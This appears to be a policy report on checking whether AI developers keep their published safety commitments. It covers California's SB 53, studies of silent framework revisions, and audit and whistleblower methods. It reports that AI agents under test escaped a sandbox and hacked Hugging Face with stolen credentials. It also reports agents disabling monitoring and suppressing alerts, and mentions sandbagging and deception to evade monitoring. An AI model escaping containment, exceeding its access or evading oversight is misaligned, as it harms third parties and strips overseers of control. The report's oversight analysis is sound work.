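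A regulator could still recheck a random sample of each developer's claims. This would help catch false claims and discourage new ones, but it would not show whether changing how auditors are paid had made them more honest.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, each able to measure the same few pollutants. An AI auditor may need months to understand one developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books. New auditors would then have to learn a company's systems less often, but the auditor and the company would have more time to grow close.

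Accurate reports also need consequences. In Gujarat, pollution fell mainly at the plants that the regulator was likely to punish. If an auditor reports that an AI developer has broken a voluntary promise, but no regulator, customer or investor responds, the developer has little reason to change.

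## How AI developers' published commitments compare with their conduct

Since January 1, 2026, large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks can face a legal penalty under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The promises in these frameworks had previously been voluntary. Outsiders can read what developers promise and, with some effort, trace how the promises change, but they have much less evidence of whether developers keep them.

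### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer:

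- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them
- chooses protective measures, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outsiders to assess the risks and the protective measures
- protects unreleased models from theft
- makes sure that its staff carry out the framework
- manages the risks of using its own models, including that a model gets around oversight.

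SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not set capability thresholds or specify which protective measures are good enough, so a company with a vague framework has little to violate. The law mainly targets the gap between a developer's written policy and its practice, and leaves each developer to judge whether its controls would reduce the risk.

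When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who believed a faulty internal report, as Equifax's security chief believed the clean scans, might therefore escape liability if trusting the report was reasonable.

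The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In the deterrence model, a developer would not spend $2 million to keep a commitment merely to avoid one $1 million penalty, even if the state were certain to detect the violation. The model's *L* may be larger in practice, because a developer can commit several violations and lose customers or staff over them.

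### Scoring what companies disclose and what they promise

In 2023, AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero because they had disclosed nothing that earned credit. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54%, close to the overall average for all the commitments.

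A score of zero could mean that the company neglected its security, or that it protected its weights well and said nothing, partly to avoid helping attackers. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for disclosing nothing at all, since a company can say, without describing its defenses, that an outside firm tested them. OpenAI's high score of 83% means that it publicly reported doing much of what it had promised, but such reports are often self-attestations.

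Stelling and colleagues measured something different, how much the twelve safety frameworks promise. They took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best promise that any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing promises |
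|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Protective measures | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the frameworks are measured against rules that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. That does not explain the gap between the two columns, since every commitment counted in the higher figures already appears in a competitor's framework. The gap is largest for governance, perhaps because AI companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the whole industry.

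Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's written framework may not match its practice, so Anthropic's 34% does not show how faithfully the company follows its framework. Comparing that figure with Wang and colleagues' scores would not measure the gap between text and practice either, because the two studies examined different promises.

### Changes that the developer does not announce

Developers also revise their frameworks, sometimes without disclosing every change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu compared the changes between successive versions with what each developer published about them. A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result.

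Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model every three months, and the next version says every six months. The developer could describe this change in three ways:

- **Announced:** "We now test every six months instead of every three."
- **Partially announced:** "We have revised our testing schedule." Readers know where to look but not that testing has become less frequent.
- **Silent:** The developer describes the revision but does not mention testing.

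Zhu calculates a "silent revision rate" in two ways. The lenient rate counts only silent changes, while the strict rate adds the partially announced ones:

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

If a developer makes ten material changes in a revision and announces four, partially announces three and leaves out three, the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10 = 30% and the strict rate is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%.

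Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers. For eight of the revisions, the developer published some account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The share of changes left unannounced is 64% if partial announcements count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate).

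| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

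The table is a poor basis for ranking companies. Microsoft's strict rate is based on 21 changes and has a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 95%. The table also makes Anthropic look less open than it is, because it omits five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. xAI does not appear because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision. By then, SB 53 required developers to publish a justification for a "material modification," but the law does not define that term, so Zhu's count alone does not establish a violation.

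The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a developer loosens three related commitments and describes the changes in one vague line, that counts as three changes it did not clearly announce. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Which way the commitments moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 commitments, and if these are included, the 230 changes make up about 48% of the total. These counts do not show whether the additions made up for the losses, because losing one promise to pause could matter more than gaining ten promises to publish reports.

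Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict measure, they failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version compares progress only with "historical rates," which gives an outside checker no number to test against, yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access. In the next version, it kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and it did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

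AI models did most of the coding, which is a weakness of the study. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed and uncertain ones. Other runs and two other Claude models rechecked all or part of the work, but no human besides Zhu coded the commitments independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, so a check by people or by another company's models would be useful.

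The models agreed well on which changes were material and less well on whether a developer had announced a change fully or partially. On a sample of 50 commitments, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two other models' codes and 58% under Zhu's final codes. The main results therefore do not depend on which model did the coding, but all the models followed rules that Zhu wrote.

### A duty to list the changes

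SB 53 requires a developer to explain why it made a material change to its framework. The European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both with a general statement that leaves readers unable to find the individual changes. Three of the eight revisions came before SB 53 took effect and five after, and the strict rate was 60% before and 67% after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but there is no sign that it helped.

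Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would satisfy this requirement. Anthropic made five material changes when it revised its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five, but only three were clear from the two written summaries.

Developers could comply with such a rule on paper by publishing a redline that buries a few important edits among hundreds of trivial ones. A list of changes is more useful if readers can check it against the old text. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, lists the changes across four versions, but the company has removed the three earlier versions from its website. Developers have also replaced nine files without changing the version number, and two of those replacements made material changes.

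The duty would matter to anyone who checks a developer against its framework. An assessor who reads only the current version will miss any earlier weakening, and may find full compliance with a promise that used to be much stronger.

### Commitments that developers break, change or outgrow

A developer can let down people who relied on its framework in three ways, and each calls for different evidence. It may break a commitment while it is in force, which is a policy-practice gap. It may change the commitment first and then follow the new version. Or it may keep the commitment and find that it was not enough, which is a means-ends gap. People arguing about AI companies in public often call all three broken promises.

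In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its responsible scaling policy with version 3.0, which removed its unilateral commitments to pause and separated what it would do itself from what it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic disclosed the main change and published a long explanation of why it was loosening the unilateral commitments, which is different from secretly ignoring them. Readers may still think the decision was wrong, or that a safety promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

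Anthropic was less open about the rest of the revision. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic did not mention 27 of the changes in its account of the revision. For instance, it did not say that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved commitments about security audits to the separate compliance document. Anthropic published redlines for its other recent revisions but not for this one, its largest.

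SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. A company that expects to miss a commitment can therefore change the commitment first. The date of each version matters because conduct that breaks the framework in January may comply with a revised version in March.

### Grok 4's missing model card

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's safety tests. Researchers at competing companies criticized the omission. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. It published a model card in August.

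Releasing the model this way departed from common industry practice, but it is less clear that it broke a promise. xAI's own framework was still a draft, and the 2024 Seoul commitments, which xAI had joined, called for public transparency but did not specifically require a model card on the day of release. xAI replaced the draft that August. Zhu found that the new version weakened a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards, and that xAI published no account of the changes.

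SB 53 now requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, so a large developer that published its test results a month late would risk a penalty.

### The Midas Project's claims about OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the framework, OpenAI assigns the model to one of three risk tiers for each kind, and the tier determines the protective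 measures.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these models use OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and do not assign any of the tiers. Under that framework, the company rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's incidents had recently brought to public attention.

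OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements."

Anyone can confirm that the published reports contain no tiers. The legal implications depend on what happened inside the company. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but did not publish them, it may have left out something that SB 53 requires, since the law calls for a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow the framework itself. OpenAI's reply suggests a third possibility, that its evaluations under the older framework count as the assessments that the newer one describes. That position is easier to defend for cyberattacks, which both documents cover, than for loss of control.

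The Midas Project can publicize a possible violation but cannot enforce SB 53. Its claims also show that a developer's commitments can be harder to check when it has two overlapping documents. An assessor would first need to establish which document binds the company, and then whether work done under one satisfies the other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

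OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53 because, according to state officials, it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Assembly's analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A developer could therefore follow the reporting rule while the public learned nothing about an attack like this one.

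In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover an attack on the developer's own systems, although OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development.

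### California's suit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16 under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws instead of SB 53's penalty provisions.

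The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The state says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI removes some safeguards from models while it trains and tests them.

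The allegation most relevant to paper compliance is that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies." The state's theory resembles the FTC's deception cases against companies that broke their own security promises. The complaint's introduction does not identify the policies. They may differ from the frameworks that OpenAI published, so breaching them would not necessarily violate SB 53.

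The complaint also describes the test environment as flawed and easy to exploit. That could be a means-ends gap, in which OpenAI's staff ran the sandbox and monitoring exactly as its policies required and the models escaped anyway. The legal claim that OpenAI misled people depends on a difference between its statements and the facts. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, so in principle it could succeed even if OpenAI had followed every internal policy.

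OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his claim that the problem is common, as does a separate suit that four nonprofits brought in November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that several developers were investigating thousands of attacks and losses of control. But the fact that the problem is widespread does not show that OpenAI's own statements were accurate. Equifax's staff made a similar defense when they called their company's security typical.

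Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Constantin reports that OpenAI has also been rewriting its safety rules because of the incident. These changes may reduce the danger, but they don't show whether OpenAI followed its earlier rules. The state cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure is evidence that the controls had a serious weakness, and that OpenAI was looking for weaknesses and publishing some of what it found.

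The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To interpret that number, a reader would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, what it counts as losing control and how closely it watched the agents, since closer monitoring finds more incidents.

The state and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has revealed. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those the state alleges are risky.

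### What the public record leaves out

In each of these disputes, the developer holds the evidence that would settle the main question:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did xAI test Grok 4 adequately before releasing it? | Test results and records with dates from before the release |
| Did OpenAI assign risk tiers to GPT-6 Astra? | The internal assessment that managers used when approving the release |
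| Did Anthropic come close to having to pause under its old policy? | Capability test results and records of the decisions that followed |
| Did OpenAI follow its own testing policies before the July attack? | The policies then in force, the monitoring alerts and what staff did about them |

SB 53 will give some of this information to the government but not to the public. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents without company names, so readers will not be able to compare an incident with the responsible company's commitments. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade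 secrets or security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Employees can see some of what outsiders can't. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who tell the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Whistleblowers exposed MORSECORP's false security score and accused Twitter of never building the program it was required to have. But an employee has to notice a problem and be willing to report it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a developer keeps its commitments.

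Published cases also give a poor idea of how often developers break their promises. Anyone can see on release day that a model card is missing, but a skipped internal review may leave no public trace. Detailed frameworks also give critics more to check, so the developer that publishes the most detailed one may face more accusations than a competitor that promised almost nothing.

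## Ways to verify AI developers' safety commitments

Suppose an AI developer promises that "every model above the threshold is evaluated before internal use." It must then test each powerful new model for dangerous capabilities before its staff use it, for example to write code. If the developer skips a test, outsiders may never find out, because they may not know the model exists.

At least eight methods could help check a developer's safety commitment. They differ in which gap they can expose, what access they need and how a developer could defeat them.

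| Method | Gap it can detect | Access needed | Who pays | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer certification | Policy-practice, if the officer investigates before signing | None for outsiders | Developer | The officer signs without asking questions |
| Public document review | Vague or weakened promises; missing publications | Public documents | Reviewer | Write vaguely |
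| Third-party compliance review | Policy-practice | Internal records and staff | Developer | Choose a lenient reviewer or limit the records |
| Deep-access audit | Both | Models, logs, computing records and staff | Usually the developer | Leave models off the list |
| Regulator inspection | Both | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Delay, or redact documents |
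| Whistleblower channel | Both, if an employee notices | None beyond what the employee already has | Developer or government | Retaliate, or ignore reports |
| Incident investigation | Both, after something goes wrong | Logs, messages and staff | Developer or government | Define "incident" narrowly, or keep few records |
| Tamper-evident logs | Policy-practice, by exposing altered records | Logging built into the developer's systems | Developer | Do the work on systems without the logging |

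### Certificates and published documents

An officer's certificate is easy to produce, but the executive who signs it may rely on a faulty internal report. It would be more useful if it stated facts that someone could check later, such as "staff used 37 models this year, and we tested each on the date shown."

New York and Illinois have adopted California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework. To enforce the ban, a state still needs evidence that a statement is false.

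Anyone can review public documents without permission to see whether the developer has defined "internal use" and, by comparing versions, whether it has weakened the promise. But developers publish their reports under these laws when they release a model, so a model that only staff use may never get one. The summaries of internal risks that go to state officials are confidential.

### Compliance reviews

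*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent outsider check whether a developer follows its own framework. This differs from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risk. A compliance review can therefore miss a means-ends gap. For example, a developer that gives every new model a ten-minute quiz could pass if its framework doesn't say what an evaluation must contain.

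By May 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels:

- **Minimalist.** A large accounting firm reads documents such as organization charts, board minutes and managers' signed statements, and compares them with the framework as written. The company decides when to hold a review, tells the public only that it took place, and doesn't delay any work because of the findings.
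- **More ambitious.** Every year, an accounting firm and a firm that specializes in evaluating AI models also examine internal reports and approval emails, and interview staff. They use a short list of specific controls. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in a few key areas.
- **Comprehensive.** The reviewers also see evaluation results and system logs, and may test live systems. They use a fuller list of controls, and the company publishes a summary report.

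A minimalist review could establish that the developer has a policy on internal use and that someone is responsible for it. This is close to what Google's assessor checked under the company's FTC order. At the next level, a reviewer could ask for the email approving a particular model. In a comprehensive review, the reviewer could compare the date of the test with the date staff first used the model. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two levels in their first review.

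The controls matter because many commitments are too vague to check. For example, a developer might promise to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues turn this into yes-or-no questions, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter. But if the developer writes the controls, it can choose ones it already meets. Homewood and colleagues would also let a company act only on findings it agrees with, so a developer could avoid a delay by disputing an inconvenient finding.

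Developers may worry that reviewers will leak their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers all kinds of outside parties and doesn't include how many caused no harm, so it can't be used as a leak rate for reviews. A company can reduce the risk by having reviewers read sensitive files on its premises and by logging which files they open. To check the promise about internal use, a reviewer mostly needs dates, test results and computing records, and doesn't need a copy of the model's weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

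Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because a release would raise the company's value. Private interviews can help with the fear of retaliation but do little about the financial motive.

Staff may also follow the rules more carefully when they expect a review. Homewood and colleagues suggest timing some reviews around events such as a model's release, so that staff are most careful when the risk is greatest. A review that checks a promise about internal use would have to come earlier, when the developer finishes training the model.

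### Audits with deeper access

An accurate audit of a developer's best-known model can miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers run many models at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The audited model can also become more dangerous if the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.

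Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole company, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical work | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months of testing one system, with some documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and other documents | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
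| AAL-2 | Months of work with samples of logs, records of computing use and interviews; auditors repeat some of the company's tests | Sloppy practice; test results picked to look good | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and staff | Most concealment; major undisclosed training | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
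| AAL-4 | Constant checks by several independent teams, including of hardware, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might be ready for AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

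AAL-1 is a poor check on the promise about internal use, because the auditor largely takes the developer's word for which models exist. An AAL-2 auditor can check a sample of models to find out whether staff tested them. But auditors would need to work at AAL-3, which may not be practical yet, before they could expect to find a major model that the developer had left off its list.

These audits can also expose a means-ends gap. Auditors at every level run their own tests, and at AAL-2 and above they also check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI made changes.

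Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, although staff time and delays could add considerably to that. Smaller developers would find it harder to pay, which is a reason to exempt them from the most expensive audits.

The shortage of auditors is more serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says few organizations can assess advanced models rigorously and securely. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on knowledge of advanced AI, and rate evaluation firms the other way around. The two kinds of firm could work together, with one taking responsibility for the result. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting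 auditors and creating a body modeled on the PCAOB to inspect their work.

A shortage also makes independence harder to protect. An auditor with only a handful of possible clients has a strong reason to keep each of them happy. Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, helps little if only two or three firms can do the job. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for an AAL-3 audit. At lower levels, they would let the developer pay, with safeguards such as disclosing the terms and making auditors wait before taking a job with a company they audited.

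The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders can repeat the developer's tests, try different ones or supply missing expertise. This division of labor is sensible because outsiders cannot test every version of every model before staff use it. But the Forum also describes developers deciding when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. A developer with this control can steer assessors away from a model it never tested.

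### Regulators' powers in late 2026

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that apply to the largest AI developers. The EU law gives officials the most direct power to examine a model.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
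| Outside check | Officials may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | No required audit | No required audit | Independent audit every year |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to check developers. Since August, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

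The AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, according to the text of the Act at ai-act-law.eu. The European Commission's *Article 92* adds that officials can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so they can test the model itself. Such tests could expose a means-ends gap. But a developer might delay an evaluation by answering every request with documents that look complete. The powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

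The state laws rely more on what developers write. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. They say California still needs to strengthen the network of people who can evaluate models and assess developers.

The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 called for annual outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, signed in March 2026, dropped that requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead creates a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports on incidents and internal risks. The department may add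 to developers' duties because it has broad authority to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

Illinois requires audits of AI developers, a requirement with no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, which includes a duty for developers to follow their own frameworks. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. To protect secrets, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to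 take notes.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The law doesn't define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether a firm that already earns money by evaluating a developer's models could audit that developer. Excluding such firms would protect independence but shrink an already small pool of auditors.

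State officials may see less than the auditor did. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same version to the state, and it may still redact the report if officials ask to see it. Lawmakers apparently expected the state to hold some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts such reports from public records requests, but the law does not entitle officials to one. Officials will therefore have trouble judging whether a redaction protects a secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

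The penalty for skipping an audit is also low. A first violation can cost at most $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. In the deterrence model, a developer that cared only about money would have little reason to commission that audit the first time. A second violation could cost $3 million, and a public lawsuit might cost more than either penalty. A developer could also comply by buying a cheaper, weaker audit. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for testing advanced models' capabilities.

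Standards for testing models will probably keep changing, which is a better reason to update audits than to delay them. Tests for dangerous capabilities may be out of date within a year, but developers can still be required to finish testing before they use a model internally. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit state the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If those conditions change, the conclusions would lapse until someone checks again.

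### Whistleblowers and incident investigations

Auditors usually begin with information the company supplies, which may omit an untested model. An employee may already know about the model, or an investigator can find it by tracing an incident it caused.

Under the Illinois law, large developers must let certain employees report serious dangers or violations anonymously within the company. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Employees can also call a state hotline.

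These rights belong to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster might be the first to notice an unlisted model but might not be in this group. However, the state's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report violations. The company runs the internal reporting channel, so a channel outside its control is a useful alternative, as the experiment with comment forms in Indonesian villages suggests.

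Brundage and colleagues propose paying rewards to people who report computing that the developer has not accounted for. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received a reward under the False Claims Act, but the Illinois AI law has no comparable reward. Penalties go to a state fund, and private citizens cannot sue under the law. Rewards might also encourage false reports, so investigators would need to check each claim against the records.

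An incident investigation can show in detail how a control failed, but only after the failure has caused trouble. It also depends on the company's records, and both GoDaddy and Equifax lacked some that investigators needed.

New York and Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the first report has to include little more than the date, a short description, and why the incident qualifies. Both states share California's narrow definition of such an incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably go unreported there too.

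### Checking one promise step by step

To check that "every model above the threshold is evaluated before internal use," an auditor must first decide what the words mean.

| Words in the promise | A reading that makes it easy to keep | A reading that an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| "Every model" | Each model with a product name | Each version with different weights, including versions adapted for a special purpose |
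| "Above the threshold" | Above a level of capability that the developer estimates | Trained with more than a stated amount of computing, counting all earlier training |
| "Evaluated" | Somebody ran some tests | Staff completed a listed set of tests, and a named person approved the results |
| "Before" | Around the same time | The approval has an earlier time than the first use |
| "Internal use" | Use across the whole company | Any use outside the team that tests the model |

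If a commitment applies to models above a threshold of dangerous capability, the developer may not know which models it covers until after testing them. A threshold based on computing power avoids this problem but may miss a small model that is unusually capable.

The auditor should agree on these definitions with the developer before looking at any cases, and record which version of the framework applied on each date. If the framework allows the lenient reading, the developer has not broken its promise, but the auditor can report that the promise is weak.

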